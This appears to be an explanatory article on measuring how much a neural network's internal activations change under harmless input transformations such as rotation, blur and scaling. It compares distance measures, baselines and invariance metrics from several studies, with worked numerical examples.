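# Activation sensitivity to harmless input changes as a measure of neural-network robustness

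## What does it mean for activations to be sensitive to a harmless change?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "bicycle". To get from the picture to the label, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Activation sensitivity measures how much those values change when someone alters the picture in a way that should not affect the label, such as turning it slightly, blurring it or rescaling it. Researchers compare this change with a baseline, such as the distance between the activations of two unrelated pictures. They use the measure to study robustness, a network's ability to keep working when its inputs vary.

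### One photograph, turned by ten degrees

A network receives a colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on each side, as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The first layer combines neighbouring numbers into new ones, the second layer combines those, and so on. An activation is the number that one unit inside the network produces for a given input. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture and produces one activation for each filter at each position, so 64 filters on a 112 × 112 grid produce 802,816 activations. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of all its activations for that input. The readout, the last part of the network, turns a representation into a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

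Turning the photograph by ten degrees changes nearly every pixel value, because the dog's outline falls on different pixels and the software has to interpolate between the old ones and fill the empty corners. In an early layer, a unit that responds to a vertical edge at one spot may become inactive while another unit, which responds to a tilted edge, becomes active. Later units tend to respond to larger parts, such as an ear or a muzzle, and may change less. Suppose the readout gave "dog" a score of 8.0 and its strongest rival, "wolf", 5.0 for the original picture, and gives them 6.5 and 6.0 for the turned one. The answer is still "dog", so checking only the label would miss that the margin, the gap between the two scores, has shrunk from 3.0 to 0.5.

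Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, tested this case on a network that sorts celebrity portraits by hair (black, blond, brown, gray or none). They divided the activations at each of four layers into groups and recorded which groups each portrait fell into before and after rotation. Rotating the portraits by ten degrees, with no other change, left 91.6% of the group assignments the same. Accuracy was 96.3%, evidently measured against the network's own original answers, since unrotated portraits score 100%.

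### When a change stops being benign

A benign perturbation is a change to the input that keeps the correct answer the same and is not chosen to cause an error. Whether a change meets the first condition depends on the task. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) writes this condition as φ(gx) = φ(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the permitted set, where φ(x) is the true label of x. For handwritten digits, only small rotations meet the condition, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a 1 turned by 90 degrees becomes the Chinese character for one.

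Engineers run into the same limit when they enlarge a training set with altered copies of its pictures. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) uses rotation for general photographs but not for house numbers. It also avoids sideways shifts for house numbers, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. The limit can differ between classes even within one dataset. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) compares a network that learns a single range of rotations for all digits with one that learns a separate range for each digit. On test digits with tighter rotation limits for 6 and 9, the network with separate ranges was slightly more accurate, as expected, at 97.49% versus 96.90%.

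Whether a change is harmless also depends on its severity. A slightly blurred photo of a dog still plainly shows a dog, but heavy enough blur leaves a grey smear with no correct answer to preserve. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes the same point about random speckle, which can be benign or destructive depending on its strength. Its test set, ImageNet-C, therefore applies each of 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

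Someone who knows what the picture shows has to judge whether a rotation is benign. If a rotation counted as benign until the network's answer flipped, every network would be robust by definition. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, mapped such thresholds for two well-known classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet, and found that they vary with the class and the transformation. The score for an orange stays constant at any angle, while the score for objects that are symmetrical about an axis drops and then recovers at 180 degrees.

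The second condition, that nobody chose the change to cause an error, rules out some changes that leave the object in full view. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) pasted boxes onto pictures given to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They measured the flip rate, the share of perturbed inputs for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. In one small model it was 4.3% for empty boxes, 6.4% for boxes of random characters and 19.2% for boxes with text naming one of the answer options. That text always named an option other than the one the model had already picked, and the researchers liken its effect to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a model's input. Only the empty and random-character boxes can count as harmless under this condition, although the study classes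 all three kinds as natural perturbations.

### Three things that go by the name of robustness

For a classifier, robustness usually means output-level robustness, which is how well the final answer or the classifier's accuracy holds up when the input is perturbed. Researchers use the same word for tests that differ more than readers might expect.

One test, defined by Hendrycks and Dietterich, averages over natural perturbations. For a picture x drawn at random and a perturbation ε drawn roughly as often as it occurs in the world, it measures how often the network f gives the same answer as before, f(ε(x)) = f(x). They use a second version for corruptions, which measures how often the answer is correct. Neither version uses changes tailored to the network.

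Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err. The test allows any addition δ to the pixel values whose size stays below a fixed limit, normally too small for a person to notice, and measures the network's performance under the most damaging one. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) point out in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* that this leaves out most natural variation, since no small addition to the pixels will produce a rotation or a snowfall. A rotated photo of a dog differs greatly from the original pixel by pixel, though any viewer takes it for the same picture, while an adversarial copy may be almost identical to the original and still be classified as a bicycle. Adversarial tests and tests of natural variation therefore use largely separate sets of changes.

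Distribution shift is a dataset-wide difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network on pictures of cats and dogs, 90% of which had a coloured patch pasted on them, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network scored 96.5% on new pictures that followed the same rule and 54%, close to chance, when the patch colours were random. The animals were as easy to recognise as before, but the patch no longer indicated which animal was shown. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, give the example of medical scans, which vary with the patients, the imaging protocol and the equipment.

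The difference between a natural perturbation and a distribution shift is partly how many inputs change. Rotating one photograph by ten degrees is a perturbation, which becomes a shift when applied to every photograph in a test set. Robey and colleagues treat the change from ordinary ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-C as a distribution shift. Improving one kind of robustness doesn't necessarily improve another. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), training against adversarial perturbations can lower robustness to distribution shift, though under some conditions it can raise it.

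### Staying the same and changing predictably

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines two terms for how a function f, which can be a whole network or any one layer of it, responds to a transformation t of its input. The function is invariant to t if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. A classifier that answers "dog" for both the upright photograph and the turned one is invariant in this case. The function is equivariant if f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ is a fixed transformation of the output. A network that traces the dog's outline ought to be equivariant, because when the photograph turns by ten degrees, the outline should turn with it.

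The transformation t′ of the activations need not resemble the transformation t of the input. For example, rotating a picture can shift a layer's activations sideways. Invariance is the special case in which t′ changes nothing, and it is easier to measure because t′ is already known.

A representation can change in response to a harmless input change without being faulty. For example, it may encode a dog's angle in an orderly form that the readout ignores. Complete invariance can be worse, since a network with the same activations for every picture cannot distinguish a dog from a bicycle.

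Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) introduced the earliest measure of invariance inside a network in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They tested whether a unit that fires for an input keeps firing when the input is transformed. A unit "fires" when its activation passes a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires for about 1% of random inputs. They took the inputs that excite the unit most, transformed each one slightly (for example, by rotating it less than 15 degrees), and measured how often the unit still fired. The score is this rate divided by the unit's firing rate on random inputs. If a unit that responds to faces fires for half of the rotated faces, it scores 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. Dividing by the random rate keeps a unit that fires for everything from scoring high, since both of its rates are 1 and its score is therefore 1.

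The test inputs were synthetic stripe patterns and patches of natural video. Each video patch was compared with the same spot up to five frames earlier or later. In stacked autoencoders, which learn layer by layer to reproduce their own input, invariance rose only modestly over three layers, but retraining the best network of each depth 100 times showed that the rise was not due to chance. Invariance rose much more in a convolutional deep belief network, which has some tolerance to small shifts built in. Its score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second.

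Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the method's 1% threshold, and that the network's overall score averages only a top-scoring share of the units, with no rule for choosing that share. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis, adds that the method assumes individual units specialise in particular invariances. The thesis instead measures how strongly the activations respond to a harmless transformation relative to a baseline. This is what "sensitivity" means in activation sensitivity.

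### Changing the input or changing the activations

This experiment is easy to confuse with one in which a researcher leaves the photograph unchanged, alters the activations and observes the effect on the answer. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) does this by adding random noise after every layer while keeping the input and the network's weights fixed.

Adding noise to the activations and adding noise to the input can give different results. Ren and colleagues trained networks on data with a growing share of random labels. As that share grew, it took less noise in the activations to change a typical answer, but noise in the input showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Their explanation is that a change to the input must pass through the earlier layers, so it can move a later layer's representation in only a limited set of directions, whereas noise added directly to that layer can move it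 in any direction. This restriction is useful for measuring activation sensitivity, because the aim is to find out what a rotated or blurred photograph does to the network, and movements that no photograph could cause are irrelevant.

### Why look inside at all?

One reason to measure activations as well as answers is that activation sensitivity can be measured without labels. Measuring accuracy requires someone to say what each picture shows, while measuring activation sensitivity requires only the picture and its altered copy. The flip rate needs no labels either, but it requires a network that gives answers. The networks that Goodfellow and colleagues studied had learned from unlabelled images and had no classes to choose between, so the only other way to judge their features was to build a classifier on top of them.

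A second reason to measure activations at each layer is that this can help locate where an error began, such as in the first filters or in the readout, which the wrong answer alone does not show. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language models. At every layer, perturbations that changed the answer moved the activations further, on average, than perturbations that did not.

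The remaining reason is reuse. Gupta and Passerone describe how developers now take large pre-trained vision networks and use their representations as the starting point for other tasks. The assistant LLaVA, for example, feeds the output of an existing image encoder, CLIP, into a language model. Wani and colleagues found that a model can keep its answer while its representation drifts a long way. A drift that doesn't affect one readout may lie in a direction that another depends on. If a developer attaches a new readout to the dog classifier, say to judge the animal's posture, that readout may not be stable when the photograph is turned, even if the old label was.

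## How is the change in activations measured, and compared with what?

It is hard to judge whether a drift is large enough to disrupt a new readout without measuring it. To measure it, researchers choose the transformations and their strengths, a layer, a distance measure and a baseline. They then record the layer's representation of each picture before and after the change, divide the distance between the two by the baseline, and average over many pictures. Research groups make these choices differently, so they can report different values of "sensitivity to rotation" for the same network.

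### From a pair of pictures to one figure

Quiroga and colleagues use three sets of 25 transformations, each of which includes leaving the picture unchanged. One set rotates the picture, one shifts it by 5%, 10% or 15% in eight directions, and one rescales it, sometimes in height or width only. The scale factors run from 0.5 to 1.25, because enlarging a picture further tends to push important parts of the object out of the frame. When a picture shrinks, they fill the space around it with reflections of the picture instead of a plain colour, which keeps the pixel values close to those of ordinary pictures. With a plain border, the measurement would mix the network's response to a smaller object with its response to the unfamiliar border.

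Very weak transformations cause a different problem. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) warped pictures smoothly, as if they were printed on a rubber sheet. When a warp moved points by much less than a pixel, the result depended heavily on how the software interpolated between pixels, so they used warps that move points by about one pixel.

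The researcher then picks a layer and passes the original picture and the altered copy through the network with its weights fixed. The layer's activations form two vectors, h for the original and h′ for the copy. Many studies use the layer just before the readout, whose vector is often called an embedding or latent representation. In ResNet50, a version of the ResNet classifier, this vector has 2,048 numbers.

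Two distances between h and h′ are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It depends only on their directions, so it is 0 when they point the same way, even if their lengths differ.

Activations have no natural unit, so a Euclidean distance of 12 may be tiny in one layer and huge in another. Researchers therefore usually divide the distance by the control distance, which is the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated pictures in the same layer. A result of 0% means that the representation did not move, and 100% means that it moved as far as it typically would if the picture were replaced with an unrelated one.

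Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, applied the whole procedure to microscope images of colon tumours. They cut the slides into small tiles and passed each tile and a transformed copy through seven pre-trained encoders, networks that turn a picture into an embedding for other software to use. Six encoders were trained on tissue slides and one on ordinary photographs. They measured the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings and divided it by the average distance to a random, untransformed tile. They ran 392 experiments, one for each combination of two slide collections, four resolutions, seven encoders and seven conditions (six transformations and the random comparison).

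In all the encoders, transformed tiles lay closer to their originals than random tiles did on average, but never at zero distance. Colour changes moved the embeddings further than flips and crops did. For the encoder trained on photographs, a vertical flip moved the embeddings more than a horizontal one, which fits its training, since photographs, unlike tissue, have a right way up. Zöllner and colleagues leave open whether the more sensitive encoders do worse at diagnosis.

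### Three vectors and two distances

To illustrate how the choice of distance affects the result, suppose a layer with two units has the representation h = (3, 4) for the original picture, (4, 3) for the rotated copy and (0, 5) for an unrelated picture.

| Distance | Original to rotated copy | Original to unrelated picture (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 | √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 | 45% |
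| Cosine | 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 | 1 − 20/25 = 0.20 | 20% |

The same rotation moves the representation by 45% of the control distance under Euclidean distance and 20% under cosine distance. All three vectors in this example have length 5, and for vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance. The cosine ratio is therefore the square of the Euclidean ratio, 0.447² ≈ 0.20.

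When the two vectors differ in length, the cosine distance can be zero even though the Euclidean distance is large. If the rotated copy gave (6, 8), every activation would have doubled while the direction stayed the same. The cosine distance would be 0, and the Euclidean distance would be 5, or 158% of the control. Which distance describes the change better depends on how the activations are used. The doubling would not affect an image search that ranks pictures by cosine similarity, but a classifier that adds up weighted activations could give quite different scores.

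Multiplying every activation in the layer by ten raises the Euclidean distance from 1.41 to 14.1 and the control distance from 3.16 to 31.6, so their ratio remains 45%. The cosine distances do not change, so their ratio remains 20%.

Raw Euclidean distance between activations can mislead because the scale of a layer can be arbitrary. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, point out that one can multiply a layer's output by any number c and divide the weights of a linear readout by c without changing the network's answers. The raw distance, however, grows c-fold, so a researcher could make any network look as sensitive as desired. To avoid the same problem, *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) divides its measure of equivariance error for linear layers by the size of the weights and of the input.

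### Other baselines

The control distance is an average of distances that can vary widely. Zöllner and colleagues found that the variance of the distances between random tiles was of the same order as their mean, so a shift of 45% of the average control distance might exceed the distance between two tiles that happen to look alike. It therefore helps to report the spread of the control distances as well as their mean. Wani and colleagues do this for vision-language models by giving the gap between the two sets of distances in standard deviations.

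Petrini and colleagues used a different baseline, random noise. For each picture, they measured how far the network's output moved under a smooth warp and under random noise that changed the pixels by the same total amount. Their index R is the typical squared movement under the warp divided by the typical squared movement under the noise. An R of 1 means that the network is as sensitive to warps as to noise of the same size.

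Untrained networks had an R of about 1. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern architectures, but did not lower it in simple fully connected networks. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between R and the error rate on new pictures was 0.97 (on logarithmic scales). The correlation with error was much weaker when the change in activations under warping was divided by the distance between unrelated pictures instead.

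The two baselines lead to different conclusions because training also changes the response to noise. Networks trained on more pictures became more sensitive to noise in every case, but their sensitivity to warps, relative to unrelated pictures, sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The ratio R measures how much more tolerant a network is of warps than of other changes to the pixels. Dividing by the control distance instead measures how far a warp moves the output compared with the spread of outputs over the dataset. The correlation shows that a link between stability and accuracy can be weak under one baseline and strong under another. It does not establish that lowering R would by itself make a network more accurate, since better architectures may both lower R and improve accuracy.

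Another baseline comes from shuffling the pairs. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) scores how well the representations of a set of pictures match those of their rotated copies, then matches each picture with another picture's copy and computes the score again. The shuffled score measures how much agreement arises by chance, which matters because a small sample can inflate some similarity scores.

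### Measuring one unit at a time

A single distance for a whole layer can hide large differences among its units. Quiroga and colleagues therefore compute a separate value for each unit. They arrange its activations in a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation, then compare the variation along the rows with the variation down the columns.

Take a unit with these activations:

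| | Upright | Turned 10° | Turned 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cup | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The variance along each row is 1, so the average over rows, which Quiroga and colleagues call the transformation variance, is 1. The variance down each column is 16, so the sample variance is 16. Their main measure, the normalized variance, is the ratio of the two:

normalized variance = transformation variance / sample variance = 1/16 ≈ 0.06

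A value of 0 means the unit is exactly invariant to these transformations. A value below 1 means its activation varies more with the choice of picture than with the transformation applied, and a value above 1 means the reverse. At 1, the two sources of variation are equal, which can happen when the dataset already contains pictures at many angles, because the differences between pictures then include differences in rotation. The researchers add that no theory establishes how small a value must be for a unit to count as approximately invariant.

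A dead unit, which gives the same activation for every picture and transformation, would produce 0/0, so Quiroga and colleagues set its value to 1 so that it is not counted as perfectly invariant. A unit that varies only with the transformation gets an infinite value. This can happen at the edges of centred pictures with a black background, where pixels are always black unless the picture is shifted. In convolutional layers, the researchers average each of the two variances over all positions of a filter before dividing, because dividing at each position first would let a few positions with almost no sample variance dominate the result.

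The division proved necessary. In a small convolutional network, the raw transformation variance was much lower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, and much lower for handwritten digits than for photographs. These differences mostly reflected the scale of the activations.

To check that normalized variance tracks invariance, Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on increasingly varied transformations and tested them all on the most varied set. Normalized variance fell as the training transformations became more varied, mainly in the fully connected layers near the output. The firing-rate score of Goodfellow and colleagues did not show this trend and often rated networks trained on transformed pictures as less invariant. The comparison is slightly inexact because Quiroga and colleagues estimated the firing thresholds from a normal distribution to save memory. They also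 tried a standard statistical test of whether a transformation changes a unit's average activation, but it classed almost every unit as not invariant, so it was useless for ranking them.

According to *Invariance and Same-Equivariance Measures for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), how invariance is distributed across layers depends only on the network's design, not on its training. The 2023 experiments partly support this. Thirty copies of a network, trained from different random starting weights, had nearly the same layer-by-layer profile, but the profile changed with the dataset and the type of transformation. The open-source library tmeasures, documented in *Transformational Measures*, computes such profiles for PyTorch networks and draws them as heatmaps.

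### Several transformations at once

A photograph may be tilted, blurred and badly lit at the same time, and measuring each change separately misses any interaction between them. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, apply several transformations together and divide the variance of each activation among them.

Suppose a unit responds to a sharp upright edge. We toss one coin to decide whether to rotate the picture and another to decide whether to blur it.

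| | Not rotated | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10 | 6 |
| Blurred | 8 | 8 |

The mean activation is 8 and the variance is 2. Averaged over sharp and blurred pictures, the activation is 9 without rotation and 7 with it, so rotation by itself accounts for a variance of 1. Averaged over rotation, the activation is 8 for both sharp and blurred pictures, so blur by itself accounts for none of the variance. The remaining variance of 1 comes from the interaction between rotation and blur, because rotation changes the activation only when the picture is sharp.

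Sobol indices express these parts as shares of the total variance. A transformation's first-order index is the share it explains by itself, which is 50% for rotation and 0% for blur. Its total index also includes every interaction involving it, which gives 100% for rotation and 50% for blur. The total indices add up to 150% because both include the interaction. First-order indices alone would wrongly suggest that blur has no effect on this unit.

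Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid the double counting and always add up to the total variance. A transformation's Shapley value is the increase in explained variance when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the transformations. Rotation adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after blur, for an average of 1.5. Blur adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after rotation, for an average of 0.5. The shares are therefore 75% for rotation and 25% for blur.

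The standard Sobol calculation also requires the variables to be independent. Kharyuk and colleagues' variables were no longer independent once they added switches that turn each transformation on or off, because the angle of a rotation has a fixed value whenever the rotation is off. They used Shapley values for that design and Sobol indices for a simpler one in which every transformation always applies. In both designs, the order of the transformations was also a variable, because erasing a rectangle and then rotating the picture gives a different result from rotating first. The object's class was another variable, and the transformations' shares of the variance can be compared with its share, much as Quiroga and colleagues use the sample variance for comparison.

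The experiments covered three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, with one set of five transformations and another of seven. The share of activation variance due to the class grew towards the output and the share due to the transformations shrank, but some units in deep layers stayed sensitive to simple changes such as the removal of colour. The order of the transformations had little effect alone but a high total sensitivity index, so it acted through interactions. Mirroring the pictures left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.2% against 56.3%, yet it accounted for a clear pattern of variance inside the networks.

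### Averaging over a group of rotations

Kvinge and colleagues used a family of measures called G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED. The G stands for a group, which here means a set of transformations with two properties. Applying any two in turn has the same effect as applying a single transformation from the set, and each transformation can be undone by one in the set. Their main example is the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees and then by 90 is the same as rotating it by 135, and rotating it by 315 degrees undoes a rotation by 45.

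The latent-space form measures invariance in the layer before the readout. Let f₁ be the part of the network up to that layer, D a set of test pictures and gx the picture x after transformation g. The formula is:

E_latent = (1/M) × (1/(|D| × |G|)) × Σ m(f₁(gx), f̂₁(x))

The sum runs over every picture x in D and every transformation g in G, and |D| and |G| are the numbers of pictures and transformations. The term f̂₁(x) is the mean representation of all transformed versions of x. The function m is the chosen distance, and the control M is its average between distinct pictures. A lower value means more invariance.

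This formula measures each version's distance from the mean of the versions, not from the original picture. If the rotation in the two-unit example were a half-turn, the group would contain only that turn and no rotation. The mean of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3.5, 3.5), and each vector is 0.71 from it. Dividing by 3.16 gives 22%, half of the 45% given by the distance between the two versions.

The softmax form applies to the final output. Softmax is the step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula is:

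E_softmax = (1/(|D| × |G|)) × Σ KL(f(gx), f̂(x))

Here f(gx) is the list of probabilities for the transformed picture, and f̂(x) is the mean of these lists over the group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, p, differs from another, q. It equals the sum of p × log(p/q) over the labels and is 0 when p and q are equal. Unlike the latent-space form, this formula has no control.

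A third form tests for equivariance inside convolutional layers by checking whether each filter's activation map rotates by 45 degrees when the image does. This requires assuming how the hidden activations should change, and Schlesinger and colleagues show that a wrong assumption can make networks that are equivariant by design appear not to be. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* and *SEIS* (2026) propose measures that do not require knowing in advance how the activations should change.

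### What the 2022 experiments found

Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks whose layers are built to be equivariant to 45-degree rotations. They trained ten of each on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and every network classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. They left out the digit 9, which looks like an upside-down 6, and covered the corners of every picture with a circular mask so that a turned square frame would not reveal the rotation. They computed the control M on 200 test pictures and the other measures on 50, after finding that more made little difference.

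The networks with built-in equivariance were more invariant than the ordinary networks when measured by Euclidean distance in the latent space, but less invariant when measured by cosine similarity. The reversal disappeared when Kvinge and colleagues left out the control M. Versions of the same digit did lie closer together in the networks with built-in equivariance, but the ordinary networks seemed to spread different digits further apart. For example, suppose one network moves a digit by 0.01 against a control of 0.05, and another moves it by 0.02 against a control of 0.20. The second network moves the digit twice as far but has a ratio of 10%, compared with 20% for the first. The researchers also suggest that cosine similarity may be poorly suited to exact equivariance because it ignores the length of a vector.

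The ordinary networks' convolutional layers showed little sign of learning equivariance, apart from a small jump at the start of training, but the networks' latent representations and outputs became more invariant as training went on. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that these networks acquire invariance mostly in their last layers and not through a chain of equivariant ones. That conclusion covers simple equivariance, in which each filter's map rotates with the image. A preliminary search of ordinary networks found no filters that were rotated copies of one another, but it could not rule out every more complicated pattern.

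The researchers then added untrained networks with random weights and tested all three types on unfamiliar images, including noisy and inverted digits, handwritten characters from other alphabets and grey photographs. In the latent space, the untrained networks were by far the least invariant. Ordinary trained networks came much closer to those with built-in equivariance, so some of the invariance they had learned carried over to new kinds of images. But at the softmax output, the untrained networks looked far more invariant than either trained type.

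The likely explanation is that an untrained network gives almost the same probabilities for any picture, so rotating the picture changes them little. Dividing this change by the difference between two unrelated pictures would reveal the problem, because that difference would also be small and the ratio would no longer be low. The softmax form has no such control, so a low value is hard to interpret without knowing the network's accuracy.

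Which networks appear more invariant can depend on the measure. Kvinge and colleagues trained four well-known architectures to recognise vessels in overhead images, starting either from random weights or from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Measured by Euclidean distance in the latent space, the networks that started from random weights were more invariant to rotation, perhaps because most objects in ImageNet appear the right way up. Results at the softmax output were mixed.

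They also measured invariance to mirroring in four networks based on the ResNet design. SimCLR, whose training explicitly rewards similar representations for altered copies of a picture, was the most invariant by both distances. DINO, which also learns without labels but by a different method, ranked above the two networks trained with labels by one distance and below them by the other.

### Why blur does not fit

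G-EED does not cover a set of blurs, because blur has no inverse and the set is therefore not a group. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so two pictures that differ only in fine detail can become practically identical, and further blurring does not restore the detail. The group requirement ensures that the mean f̂₁(x) does not depend on which version of a picture counts as the original. Eight rotations, for example, give the same set of versions whichever one is rotated. Blurring a blurred copy never gives back the sharp photograph, so the mean would depend on the starting picture.

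Kvinge and colleagues note that their measure also doesn't cover scaling, for a similar reason, or changes of background, which follow no known symmetry. Even rotations fit only approximately unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, because other angles require interpolation.

The group requirement also conflicts with the idea of a benign perturbation, because a group that contains a ten-degree turn must also contain that turn repeated 18 times, which puts the picture upside down. G-EED therefore cannot measure sensitivity to slight tilts alone. It also cannot be used on a task that requires telling 6 from 9 unless someone removes a digit, as Kvinge and colleagues did. Two other methods do not require a group: dividing the distance between paired representations by a control distance, and the method of Quiroga and colleagues, which accepts any finite set of transformations. Kharyuk and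 colleagues included blur in both of their sets.

### What must accompany a figure

To compare a result such as "this network's sensitivity to rotation is 20%" with another, a reader also needs to know the range of angles, the interpolation method, the treatment of the corners, the pictures used and exactly where the activations were read. Wani and colleagues recorded the last layer of a vision-language model at five points, which differed in the type of question and in whether the reading came before or during the answer. Before the answer began, the representation was more stable when the question listed the possible answers than when it was open-ended.

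The definition of distance also needs to be specified, including whether it is squared and whether it is measured from the original or from the mean of all versions. In the two-unit example, depending on these choices, the change can correctly be reported as 45%, 22% or 20%. Even with the same formula, Kvinge and colleagues advise against comparing networks whose latent representations have different numbers of units.

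Readers need to know which pictures the baseline comes from. In their tests on unfamiliar pictures, Kvinge and colleagues computed the baseline from those same pictures, and a baseline from the training digits could have given different ratios. Authors should also say whether they report a mean or a median and how many pictures and transformations they used. When Quiroga and colleagues cut both numbers from 2,304 to 24, normalized variance changed by up to 10.6%, while with 385 of each the error was at most 1.5%. A difference of a few percentage points between two networks may therefore come from the sample alone.

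It is best to publish the movement and the control separately as well as their ratio. Readers need the separate numbers to tell whether a ratio is low because the transformed versions of a picture lie close together or because unrelated pictures lie far apart.

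## Has the network lost information or only rearranged it?

The ratio of movement to control distance measures how far a representation has moved, but not whether it has lost information. A large movement is a fault only if it removes information the network needs. Some networks have to respond to harmless changes. An object detector, for example, draws a box around each object in a picture. When the dog in a photograph moves 40 pixels to the right, the box must move with it, so the activations that determine the box's position must change too.

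### Two edge detectors and a quarter turn

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit V responds to vertical edges and unit H to horizontal ones, and each unit's activation equals the contrast of the edge.

| Picture | V | H |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 8 | 0 |
| The same edge turned 90° | 0 | 8 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 |

The rotation lowers V from 8 to 0 and raises H from 0 to 8, so each unit looks fully sensitive when measured separately. The Euclidean distance between the two representations is √(8² + 8²) = 11.3, compared with 8 between the vertical edge and the blank wall. But the two values together still encode the edge. A readout that adds V and H gets 8 at either angle, and one that compares them can distinguish the edge's orientation. The rotation only swaps the two values, so swapping them back restores the original representation.

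In a layer without H, the same rotation does remove the information about the edge. V falls from 8 to 0, the same value it has for the blank wall, so no later layer can distinguish the rotated edge from the wall.

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives a general condition for when a rule can predict the new representation from the old one. Any two inputs with the same representation must still have the same representation as each other after the transformation. The layer with only V breaks this condition. A blank wall and a horizontal edge both give 0, but after a quarter turn the wall still gives 0 and the edge gives 8. Sun shows that in a linear layer, discarded information breaks the condition only if the transformation turns it into something the layer detects. The two-unit layer ignores colour, for instance, but rotating a picture never turns colour into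 edges.

Schlesinger and colleagues measured this kind of loss with the Sobel-X filter, a standard filter for detecting vertical edges. They applied it to all 65,536 possible two-tone 4 × 4-pixel images and to their rotated copies, and simplified the outputs. They calculated the normalized mutual information between the two sets of outputs, which is 1 if each output determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It was 0.195 for a quarter turn and 1 for a half turn, which only reverses the sign of the filter's outputs. A raw distance would show a large change for the half turn, although no information is lost.

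### Learning the map from examples

In a real layer, nobody knows in advance how the activations should rearrange. The convolutional form of G-empirical equivariance deviation assumes a rule, but Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, learned one from examples. For a transformation g and a representation φ, they looked for a matrix A and a vector b such that

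φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b

for every picture x. In the two-unit layer, A swaps the two entries and b is zero.

The test is informative only if the map is simple. If a representation keeps all the information in a picture, some map always exists, because one could in principle reconstruct the picture, rotate it and compute the representation again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required one linear map (plus the constant b) that works for all pictures. A linear map is also useful in practice, because classifiers and later layers often start with linear operations.

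They began with histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed representation that records the strength of edges in each direction within small cells of the picture. Mirroring the picture reorders these values exactly. A quarter turn reorders them only approximately, because most versions sort edges into nine evenly spaced directions, which a quarter turn doesn't carry onto one another. An unrestricted map from the original values to the transformed ones had a million coefficients to learn from 1,000 training pictures, and it did badly on new pictures. The best results came from allowing each transformed value to depend on only five original ones, which left 0.2% of the coefficients non-zero and made the learned map close to a reordering.

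Lenc and Vedaldi inserted a map into AlexNet after one convolutional layer at a time. They fed in transformed pictures and trained the map so that the rest of the network, which they left unchanged, would classify the pictures correctly. AlexNet's error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 43%. Without a map, it rose to 75% for pictures rotated by 90 degrees, but only to 44% for mirrored ones.

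They also tested how close each map was to the identity, which changes nothing. They ranked the layer's filters by how well each filter's old activations predicted its new ones. Starting with the best-predicted filter, they replaced the learned rules with the identity for as many filters as they could without making the network's performance more than 5% worse. They counted those filters as approximately invariant.

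| Map inserted after | Error, 90° turn | Invariant filters, 90° turn | Error, mirrored | Invariant filters, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 44% | 44% | 43% | 54% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Layer 3 | 47% | 31% | 45% | 62% |
| Layer 4 | 49% | 26% | 44% | 89% |
| Layer 5 | 53% | 22% | 44% | almost 100% |

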